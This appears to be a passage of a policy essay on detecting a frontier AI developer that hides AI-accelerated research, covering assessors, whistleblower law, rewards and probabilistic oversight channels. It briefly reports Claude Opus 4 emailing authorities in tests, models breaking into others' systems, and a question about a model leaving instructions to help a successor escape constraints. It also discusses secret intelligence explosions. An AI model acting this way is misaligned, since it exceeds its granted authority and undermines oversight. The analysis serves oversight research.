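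This rule protects readers from gossip and gives OpenAI a chance to correct misunderstandings. But if a company wanted to hide a model, its management would also learn from the rule which employee had talked, and could prepare an answer. Apollo's readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something without learning what it was. Transluce can also take concerns about access or redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee. A better agreement would let any assessor report an unlisted model to that committee at once, even if the model fell outside the agreed scope.

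### If the company ends the assessment

A developer that hosts assessors voluntarily can usually end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend against letting developers block publication of the findings, though they discuss exit clauses that would allow this while still requiring public disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part.

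Outsiders can infer more from a developer ending an assessment early if honest developers rarely do so. Suppose 10% of developers are concealing acceleration, and half of those would leave early. If only 5% of honest developers would do the same, an early exit raises the probability that a developer is concealing acceleration from 10% to 53%. If 30% of honest developers would leave early, because of cost or security worries, the probability rises only to 16%. Developers could therefore make early exits much more informative by agreeing beforehand on the few acceptable reasons for one.

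Assessors can also reduce what a company gains by ending an assessment early. If they send interim findings to the board every month, a company that ends the assessment in the fourth month cannot take back the findings from the first three. They could leave their notes with an independent third party as well, to keep them secure and prevent management from destroying them. Neither measure would reveal what the assessors would have found later.

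### Staff who hold back

Employees sometimes confide in outside reviewers, but they may also hold back some of what they know. Charnock and colleagues, citing earlier work on compliance reviews, attribute this to psychological worries, organizational pressure and fear of legal trouble. Staff can also move awkward discussions to places the assessor cannot see.

OpenAI's recent dismissals may make this worse. According to Mowshowitz, the company fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, an engineer who remembers them will think carefully before answering an assessor's question about an unreleased model. Assessors must also tell OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches them, which gives that engineer another reason to keep quiet.

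Private interviews would help if the assessor chose the interviewees and managers did not learn what anyone had said. The assessor could interview 50 people even if only three had relevant information, which would make it harder to guess who had revealed something. Anonymous questionnaires would protect staff better but make it harder to follow up. Charnock and colleagues want the contracts to preserve people's existing rights to report wrongdoing. The company could also give staff written permission to answer any question within the assessment's scope, so they could not use uncertainty about what they were allowed to say as an excuse.

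### Assessors who want to come back

An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill has reason to hold back criticism. All four of OpenAI's assessors have much to gain from further access. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, and METR is still negotiating the scope of its second one. A harsh report in January could make those talks harder. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. But he also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire, at least, does not simply do what OpenAI wants.

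Rules about personal conflicts of interest solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from work involving that developer, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But an assessor who owns no shares and never plans to work at OpenAI can still worry that their organization will lose access if they criticize the company.

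Longer agreements would reduce that worry. If a developer committed to three years and could end the agreement only for listed reasons, one unfavorable report would not put the next assessment at risk. Assessors could also rotate, so that a second organization would later examine the same records and might expose anything the first had played down. There may be too few qualified organizations for this now, but Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to create more.

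The most effective change would be to stop letting the company choose its assessor. A government or an industry body could assign one from an approved list and pay it from a fee charged to every frontier developer. The assessor would then lose nothing by offending the company, though it would have to satisfy whoever ran the list. The company would also no longer approve the scope, the staff or the interviewees, so it would probably not agree to this unless a law required it.

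## Employees who report what management hides

Some of a developer's engineers will know about acceleration even if management wants to hide it. Outside assessors need management's permission to enter the developer's offices, but the engineers already work there. They see when training runs finish, which tasks their colleagues have handed to agents, and the assumptions behind plans for the next model.

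Suppose one such engineer helps schedule the next training run at a California developer. The schedule is based on the assumption that AI has doubled the pace of research. In its latest public statement, the company said that AI had made research 1.4 times as fast, and that this was below the threshold in its safety framework. The engineer suspects that management doesn't believe its own statement. She would lose $4 million in unvested shares if she left the company now.

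### From suspicion to a report

Her best evidence is the mismatch between the two documents, because a feeling that research is going faster would prove little when honest estimates of the speedup range from 1.3 to 3. But the mismatch could still have an innocent explanation. The higher figure might include every cause of the speedup and the lower one only AI's share, or the planners might have chosen a high figure to avoid running short of computing power. To find out, she may have to ask colleagues, who could later remember that she asked.

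Next, she has to work out whether the law protects her report. If the threshold is in the framework that California's SB 53 requires, the company has probably broken that law's ban on misleading statements. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this lets employees, for the first time, correct the record on a company's safety framework, though only with the authorities.

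If the company has made no false statement, an employee needs another basis for her report. SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, but only if made by a "covered employee". That means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court could read that definition to include most people who work on safety or information security, or only a small safety team. An engineer who schedules training runs might not qualify.

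An employee's protection also depends on whom she tells. California law protects covered employees' reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside assessors. The Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

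Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. Whoever uses it gets monthly updates. Every quarter, the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses, except anyone the report accuses. This could give a board information that management left out of its papers for the board. But the law does not say who must run the channel, or forbid the company from trying to identify the person who used it. If only six people have read both documents, the contents of the report nearly identify its writer.

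The standard of proof favors her. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law, so she is protected even if she is wrong. If the company punishes her, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report.

That second rule matters because an employer can usually find another reason to fire someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that almost no one can prove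 that such a firing was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will notice the firing.

The engineer risks her job, her shares and her reputation in an industry where many people know each other. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that covered employees can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order to stop the retaliation. The state's fine for retaliating is at most $10,000, a negligible amount for a frontier developer. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties SB 53 imposes on a company that misleads, so if that office does nothing, she may have taken the risk for no result.

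### Late changes to SB 53

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected more people. A California Legislature analysis of one draft describes protections for contractors as well as employees. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Leaving out contractors matters because developers often hire them to attack models and test their safety. Outside evaluators have no legal protection from retaliation either, even if they work in the company's offices alongside engineers who are protected.

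Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the law's definition of a covered employee unprecedented and criticizes the law for lacking proper remedies and a time limit for lawsuits. The criticism about remedies is somewhat overstated, since employees can also use the remedies in California's general labor law. The narrow definition is a more serious problem for reporting acceleration, because researchers know the pace of research best and many of them have no formal responsibility for safety incidents.

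### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with senators from both parties in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their jobs. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

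The U.S. Senate bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which means a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive them.

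The bill has wide support but has not passed. Twenty-two groups endorsed it in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to the same article. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

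### Speeding up is usually lawful

Both SB 53 and the federal bill protect people who report violations or dangers. Faster research alone is neither, so whether an employee who reports it is protected depends on what else the company has done. The table shows how I expect the rules to apply in four invented cases.

| What management does | California law now | The federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
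| Says nothing while AI triples the pace of research | Protects only covered employees who reasonably see a specific catastrophic danger | Protects anyone who reasonably believes the company is ignoring a specific danger |
| Claims to be below a threshold in its SB 53 framework but plans around a figure above it | Protects any employee, who can report a violation | Protects a report only if there is also a specific danger, since the false statement breaks state law |
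| Gives buyers of its shares a false figure | Protects any employee, who can report a breach of federal securities law | Probably protects anyone, if the breach is closely enough connected with AI development |
| Lets agents start large training runs with the monitoring switched off | Protects covered employees if the danger is catastrophic, and any employee if this breaks the framework | Probably protects anyone |

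The easiest way for a company to hide acceleration is to say nothing about it, and this is also the hardest case for an employee to report. She could argue that threefold acceleration is dangerous because it leaves too little time to test each model. But a lawyer for the company would ask what specific harm she expected, and when. Her claim that everything is going too fast may be true and still not meet the standard. Even if the attorney general agreed with her, the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

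The simplest remedy is to require companies to disclose acceleration, because hiding it would then be a violation that any employee could report. Congress may be moving in this direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most powerful models, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

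A new federal law could also weaken employees' position if it replaced state rules without adding equivalent duties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the package that the FRONTIER Act came from would move frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft bill Anthropic has shared with Congress would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on risk disclosure. If Congress removed California's ban on misleading statements about safety frameworks, the engineer might no longer have a violation to report.

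### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Companies can also discourage reports through contracts. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticize it. He refused, although he believed this could cost him nearly $2 million in equity that had already vested. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the law offered him little protection, but that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the agreements.

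In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

A non-disparagement agreement can hide more than a confidentiality agreement. Someone bound only by confidentiality could still say that the method behind a developer's published estimate of acceleration looked weak, as any outsider could. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid even that, silencing the critics best able to tell the public which official claims to doubt.

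The federal bill would stop a contract from waiving an employee's right to report to the authorities. In his office's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, Senator Chuck Grassley criticizes severance and nondisclosure agreements that deter people from going to the government. But the bill does not list the press or the public among the protected recipients, so someone in Kokotajlo's position could still lose money for criticizing the company in public.

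Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some people will risk a great deal without a reward, but it is weaker evidence of how many will. Other people left OpenAI before the agreements became public, and those who signed could not easily explain why they had left.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best available evidence on who reports and why. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organization and what happened.

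Many results are ranges because some facts are unknown. For example, if 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered retaliation and three more may have, the share who did is between 57% and 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Some financial motive | 27% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
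| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence against rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider, which suggests that many tried internal channels and gave up. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is quick by ordinary standards but slow when research is accelerating.

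Beri and Baker acknowledge an important bias in their sample: lists of famous whistleblowers include people whose reports eventually succeeded and leave out those who failed or kept quiet. The study can therefore describe successful whistleblowers but can't establish why they spoke when their colleagues did not. Anonymous whistleblowers are also probably rarer in the sample than in reality, since newspapers prefer stories about named people. The finding about moral motives is more credible, because a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could have earned large rewards, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives.

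Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an office that would handle reports about AI. They want rewards worth a large share of the penalty, and penalties high enough to cancel what a company gains from breaking the law. They would ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence. The office would accept anonymous reports, protect them from hackers, and have enough staff and money to read them. It would also advise people who were unsure whether they had anything to report. It would publicize itself through press releases and training, and earn trust through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.

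The recommendation on staff matters because reports need prompt, expert review. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and paid awards to 47 people. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, but judging a disputed estimate of acceleration takes more expertise than judging most SEC tips. If a report sits unread for six months, it is too late to be useful, and the delay discourages other employees from reporting.

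### A reward large enough to matter

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, if those penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward, and neither would the federal bill. If California adopted the SEC's percentages, a whistleblower could receive $100,000 to $300,000 from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation.

She would compare this with her $4 million in unvested shares. If she puts the chance of losing her job at 25%, in the middle of the study's range for unjust dismissal, she expects to lose $1 million in shares. If she also thinks there is a 40% chance that her report will lead to a penalty, a $300,000 reward is worth $120,000 to her. Her expected loss from reporting is then $880,000, before counting legal fees or lost future earnings.

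Let *s* be her share of the penalty, *F* the penalty, *c* the chance that her report leads to one, and *W* her expected loss. Money alone would justify reporting when

s × F × c ≥ W

| Her expected loss | Penalty needed if she gets 10% | Penalty needed if she gets 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a 25% chance of losing the shares) | $25 million | $8.3 million |
| $4 million (she is sure to lose them) | $100 million | $33 million |

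Raising the percentage cannot solve this problem while the penalty stays at $1 million. Even if the employee were promised the whole penalty, the chance of that reward would be worth only $400,000 to her. Beri and Baker add that the reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and a company could arrange a violation and split the profit. They suggest paying whistleblowers in AI more than 30% of the penalty unless penalties are very large. In this example the size of the penalty matters more than the percentage, since even 1% of a European-scale fine of $1.5 billion would be $15 million.

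A reward does not have to cover the whole loss, because most people who report also care about doing the right thing. If the engineer would give up $500,000 to follow her conscience, a penalty of about $4.2 million is enough when she receives 30% of it. Kokotajlo was apparently willing to risk much more than $500,000 without a reward. Rewards would make the most difference to people who want to speak but can't afford to. Experiments conflict on whether payment weakens moral motives.

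Insurance might work better than a prize. Developers could pay into a public fund that replaced the salary and shares of anyone who lost them after a protected report. The engineer would receive up to $4 million if the company fired her, whether or not the attorney general won a case. At a 25% chance of dismissal, this would cost the fund $1 million per report on average. The fund would need a rule against weak reports from people who expect to be fired anyway, and the "reasonable cause" standard could be that rule.

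The federal bill's double back pay is a partial substitute. If the engineer earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for two years, she would receive $1.6 million plus compensation for other losses, but only if she won her case. A court might also disagree with her about what the lost shares were worth.

An employee who reports to the SEC that a developer misled its investors about acceleration can already receive a large reward. SEC penalties can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and a reward of ten percent of a $200 million penalty would be $20 million. Employees of a company that sells shares therefore have a much stronger financial reason to report a misleading prospectus than a misleading safety report.

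### Would rewards encourage leaks?

A developer could object that paying employees for information about its research will encourage them to collect trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a document that shows how fast research is going may also show how the company made it faster. A copy on an engineer's home computer is also easier to steal than one on the company's servers.

Most of the risk depends on who receives the information. A program can pay only for confidential reports to a named office, and refuse payment to anyone who also gives the material to a rival or publishes it. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before they pass a report on. Since 2016, federal law has protected people from trade secret lawsuits when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report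 a suspected violation of law. But someone who reports lawful acceleration may not be protected.

The office could also ask for less evidence. The engineer needs to show only that management planned around a figure of 2 and reported 1.4, which takes two pages and no training code. She could also give just the titles, dates and locations of the documents and let the attorney general demand them from the company. This would keep the secrets off her computer, but the company could destroy the documents if it heard about the investigation first.

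Rewards could also encourage employees to delay reporting. If each false quarterly summary counts as a separate violation, an employee who waits a year could quadruple her reward. The office should reduce payments to people who delay, as the SEC can. Beri and Baker also caution that suddenly introducing a very generous program might give companies an argument against accepting audits, and suggest that lawmakers could expand it gradually.

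### Fewer people who know

All of this depends on someone outside management's circle knowing the truth. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and most worked for organizations with more than 10,000 people. We can therefore learn little from the study about secrets shared by a few dozen people. Kokotajlo expects that kind of secrecy when AI does most of the research.

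The number of employees who know what management is hiding can matter more than how willing each one is to report it. The table extends the earlier example, in which each employee decides independently whether to report.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting in a year | 0.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 14% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 23% |

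A good reward program might make each person five times as likely to report. But if management also cut the number of people who know from 500 to 30, the chance that anyone reports would still fall from 39% to 14%. Management would also find it easier to choose 30 loyal people than 500, and those 30 would probably each own more shares.

Dividing knowledge among teams has a similar effect without anyone losing their job. A company could let one team see the benchmark scores and another see the computing budget, and have a third write the summary for California. The people who wrote the summary would not know it was false, and those who knew the true figure would not know what the company had told the state, so none of them would have reasonable cause to report a violation.

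SB 53 makes it needlessly easy for management to hide acceleration, because the summaries companies send to the state are confidential and the law doesn't require companies to show them to their own researchers. Lawmakers could require a company to show each summary to the staff whose work it describes and give them two weeks to object in writing to the state. Rivals would learn nothing new, since these employees already know more than the summary contains.

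Automation can reduce the number of employees who know about acceleration, even if management isn't trying to hide anything. Today, a person usually has to write the code for an experiment, watch it run and explain the result to someone. If agents do all three, an experiment that speeds up research may be recorded in thousands of lines of logs without anyone having seen it happen. The few people who supervise the agents may know that the work is going well without knowing how much of the company's progress comes from the agents.

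Employees replaced by AI would have less to lose by talking, and the federal bill would protect former employees. But the faster research goes, the sooner their knowledge becomes outdated.

AI agents are an unreliable substitute for human witnesses. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities after finding evidence of serious wrongdoing, if its instructions told it to act boldly. A company that wanted to prevent this could train the behavior away or deny its agents access to email. Stopping an engineer from reporting would be harder, because engineers have their own phones and can hire lawyers.

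## Evidence the company does not control, and whether weak checks add up

A developer can limit how many employees know about acceleration, but its research still needs chips, electricity and money from customers, and other companies keep records of those. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that because most research happens inside the frontier labs, observers and policymakers find it difficult to get "a strong sense" of how fast progress is accelerating. The outside records do little to remove that difficulty, because almost everything in them also has an ordinary commercial explanation.

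### What outsiders can see without the company's help

| Trace | What hidden acceleration might look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Orders that grow faster than sales | Stockpiling before a shortage |
| Data-center power | High demand at night, when few customers are active | Training runs and overnight jobs for customers |
| Cloud contracts | A sudden rush to rent machines for a few months | Higher sales, or a new data center that is late |
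| Hiring | Fewer junior researchers | Cost cutting |
| Released models | Long gaps, then large improvements | One unusually large training run |
| Computing power withheld from customers | Tight usage limits while capacity is growing | A model that is expensive to run |

Chips, electricity and contracts show how much computing power a company has, but they may reveal nothing about acceleration that comes from better methods. At Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Suppose two developers both increase their training compute fourfold each year. The first also improves its methods threefold, so its effective computing power grows 12-fold. At the second, AI has doubled that pace of progress, so effective computing power grows 12², or 144-fold, and better methods account for 144/4, or 36-fold. An outsider counting chips and megawatts would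 see the same fourfold growth at both companies.

AI agents that do research also need computing power, so an outsider could look for capacity that customer use and training don't account for. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, raises this possibility but describes the calculation as very hard. An analyst would have to know how much computing power each public model needs and how heavily customers use it. Suppose a company has 2 gigawatts of capacity. Training takes 0.5, and the analyst estimates that customers use 1.1, which leaves 0.4 unexplained. If the estimate for customers could be off by 30% either way, the unexplained part is anywhere from 0.07 to 0.73 gigawatts. The company could be running hardly any agents, or devoting more than a third of its capacity to them.

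Released models are the easiest evidence to study, but a single release can be misleading. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced two months later. Based on the jump in benchmark scores, it calculated that the length of tasks the models could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from about 12 hours to 87. The rate of progress in the post's title would mean at least a fourfold acceleration, about twice what METR later estimated from internal data. But a large training run can produce a one-time jump like this, and announcement dates don't show when the work was done.

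Revenue can mislead in a different way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate had risen.

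Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. No developer controls these records, but they mostly reflect what people achieve with the models available to them, so a model used only inside a company may not affect the records at all.

Hiring is ambiguous evidence of AI acceleration. A company whose agents do the work of junior researchers may hire fewer of them, but a company that hires many more researchers may speed up for that reason alone.

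These traces are weak evidence even together. Suppose 10% of developers are hiding acceleration, and each of the six traces is 1.2 times as likely to appear at one of them as at an honest developer. If the traces were independent, seeing all six would multiply the odds by 1.2⁶, or about 3, and raise the probability from 10% to 25%. But chip orders, power use and cloud contracts all reflect the same computing capacity. If they are counted as one trace, the probability rises only to about 19%, which might justify questioning the developer but would not justify a penalty.

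### Could a company keep a very fast speedup secret?

The essay on secret intelligence explosions covers an extreme case where AI does so much of the research that models quickly surpass people in every important field. Its author thinks a company is somewhat unlikely to do this secretly, but finds the possibility plausible and worrying. The essay lists five objections to that possibility: the company may need customers to train its best models, foreign spies would find out anyway, employees would talk, data centers are too big to hide, and investors want to see products.

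The author's most developed reply is about employees. A project that relies on AI workers needs fewer people, and its managers can control AI workers in ways that human staff would never accept. They can record everything an AI writes, interrogate it and erase its memory. They could also move junior researchers to other teams to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. AI could help them monitor staff computers and keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive work. A reviewer of the essay objected that AI companies respect their employees' wishes and are slow to reorganize. The author considered this objection reasonable but not decisive if senior leaders wanted secrecy.

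Outsiders could see the data centers, but the buildings would look the same whether they served customers or ran research agents. The company would also have built most of them before the speedup began. If outsiders asked why its best model was not for sale, the company could say that the model cheated on tasks too often to be released. That might be true, and a careful company would give the same reason.

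The author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, roughly the middle of a range from $70 million to $2 trillion. Private companies have financed projects of this size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia. A developer could also raise money by continuing to sell weaker models, or by offering limited access to its best one to a few rich customers such as trading firms. Anthropic's share offering shows that a developer can seek more than $50 billion from investors, but raising it from the public requires filing documents that anyone can read. Secrecy would be easier for a company that had already raised the money.

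The essay has weaker answers to the other two objections. If training the best models requires millions of customers, keeping those models internal would slow the company down. Foreign spies might well find out, but would have no reason to tell the public.

In the replies, one reader argued that the evidence so far counted against secrecy and that a sudden jump was unlikely. The reader added that if only one or two companies could produce such a jump, governments would know whom to watch. The author answered that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden outside. If a company accelerated progress threefold and released a model every four months, each release would contain a year of progress at the old pace. The public would eventually notice, but only after the company had used the model.

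Another reader suggested that a company could spread false leaks so that nobody would believe a real one. A whistleblower would then need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a convincing amount of internal correspondence. This made the author somewhat more optimistic that an employee would be believed, but someone first has to know enough to take the right documents.

### How far ahead are the insiders?

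In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders estimate the value of what people inside an AI company know that others do not. They compare joining a frontier developer with owning a crystal ball that shows what an outsider will know *n* months from now, and ask what *n* would make the two equally useful for making AI go well. Their median guess is 2.5 months, close to the median answer from the company staff they asked.

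Buck and Anders reach this figure by judging three kinds of knowledge. They think insiders' biggest advantage is knowing how companies train models to behave safely and how managers react to problems. Early knowledge of new models' abilities comes next. OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, but competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after internal use began, though it had not released the model. They consider secret methods the least important kind, partly because openly available models are not far behind.

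This is a guess about information useful for safety research in general. It may be too low for acceleration, which can come from the secret methods that Buck and Anders give the least weight. It also applies to a well-connected researcher who hears gossip from several companies, and an official in Sacramento probably hears less.

A gap of 2.5 months also matters more when research is faster. At an acceleration of 4, it represents ten months of progress at the old pace. Buck and Anders expect the gap to grow if AI research puts one company so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models quickly. Gossip might also stop, which would remove one of the few sources of information that don't come from management.

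### What a subpoena adds

In August 2026, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic after models from both companies had broken into other organizations' systems (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*). Only Johnson could arrange the hearings, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. The Democrats could write letters, but the companies could decide how much to answer. They asked OpenAI, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

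Anthropic's response did not satisfy the members of Congress who had questioned it. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar criticized the company's "unwillingness to provide Members of Congress with the information we requested" and asked about an internal research model involved in an incident in June. The members could ask about that model because the incident had already revealed it.

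The Federal Trade Commission has the legal power to require answers. It demanded documents in October and has since demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency also plans to subpoena third parties, according to CBS News. Their evidence could be particularly useful for investigating acceleration, because a developer cannot edit a cloud provider's bills or a chip maker's delivery records.

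A subpoena makes it risky to lie or destroy documents, but an agency needs legal authority and a reason to use one. The hacked organizations gave the FTC and Congress a reason. For hidden acceleration, the reason would have to come from another source, such as an employee's tip, a strange gap in the computing figures or a prospectus that contradicts a safety report. METR's November report was a reason to ask Anthropic for more information.

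The request also has to be specific. If an agency asks for everything about acceleration, it may get thousands of pages on engineering. It would do better to ask for the estimate used to plan the next training run, its date, and the list of models staff were using that day.

A subpoena comes only after something has raised suspicion, so it should count as a second stage rather than another independent channel. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something raises suspicion, a 50% chance that officials then act, and a 60% chance that the documents they obtain prove concealment. The subpoena would then expose the company only 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6).

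Routine inspections do not depend on suspicion. Nuclear inspectors can look at a control panel without a tip, and an AI inspector could check the central computing accounts every month in the same way. That would require a law and a staff of experts. Until a government has both, it will mostly investigate companies that have already had a visible accident.

### When several weak checks make a strong one

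Suppose three channels each have a 30% chance of detecting hidden acceleration within a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

This is the best argument for combining imperfect checks. It fails if all three channels rely on the same records from management, because one false record can then mislead them all.

Let *t* be the chance that the truth gets into the shared records, and *d* the chance that a channel notices it there. With *n* channels, the chance of detection is

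t × (1 − (1 − d)^n)

In each row of the table, a single channel has a 30% chance of success.

| Chance that the records contain the truth | Chance that each channel notices it | Three channels | Ten channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% | 47% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Oversight channels that share the same records are limited by the quality of those records, no matter how many channels there are. When the records are poor, lawmakers gain more by finding a new source of evidence than by having someone else review the same records.

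Boards and governments mostly rely on management, which prepares both the directors' papers and the summaries that go to the state, so a misleading acceleration figure can easily appear in both. Assessors are partly independent because they bring their own judgment, which is how METR could conclude that Anthropic's August report understated acceleration, but much of their evidence comes from the company. The Indian Express reported that METR described its supply of information at Anthropic as "relatively narrow" and said the company had denied a few of its requests. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic had shared with it some of the non-public evidence behind that report. A reviewer's agreement with a report is therefore weaker evidence if both used the same tests.

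Employees are a separate source because they see the work themselves. Outside traces are too, since suppliers and customers create them.

If a board, a government report, an assessor and employees each had a 30% chance of detecting hidden acceleration, and all four were independent, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 76%. If the board, the report and the assessor all depend on management's records and together have only a 30% chance, adding employees raises the total to 51%. If the assessor can also inspect the computing accounts and stored models directly, that adds a third independent source, also with a 30% chance, and the total rises to 66%.

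Management can reduce these chances by telling fewer people. In the earlier example, where 30 people knew the secret, the chance that any of them reported it within a year was about 3%. The total chance then falls from 51% to 32% if the assessor relies on management's records, but only from 66% to 52% if the assessor has direct access. Direct access is therefore most valuable when employees are least likely to report the project, provided the project appears in the accounts.

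More channels also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent channels wrongly flags an honest company 10% of the time, at least one will flag it 27% of the time. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut false alarms to about 3%, but it would cut detection from 66% to 22%. A sensible rule would let one alarm trigger a request for documents and require corroboration before any penalty.

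### Detection in time

These chances are for a whole year, and a developer may not need that long. The essay on secret intelligence explosions describes a hypothetical one that lasts only a few months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improving AI could speed up capabilities relative to society's ability to understand and respond.

If the chance of detection is the same every month, a shorter period cuts it sharply.

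| Time in which detection would still help | Three independent channels | Three channels that share one source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 66% | 30% |
| 4 months | 30% | 11% |
| 2 months | 16% | 6% |

Three independent channels monitored for four months are only as likely to detect hidden acceleration as one channel monitored for a year. If the lead becomes secure after four months and a government needs two months to respond, detection must happen within the first two months, so only the last row of the table matters.

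The process can be slow even when a company cooperates. In Anthropic's case, nearly four months passed before METR published its view, on November 5, that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

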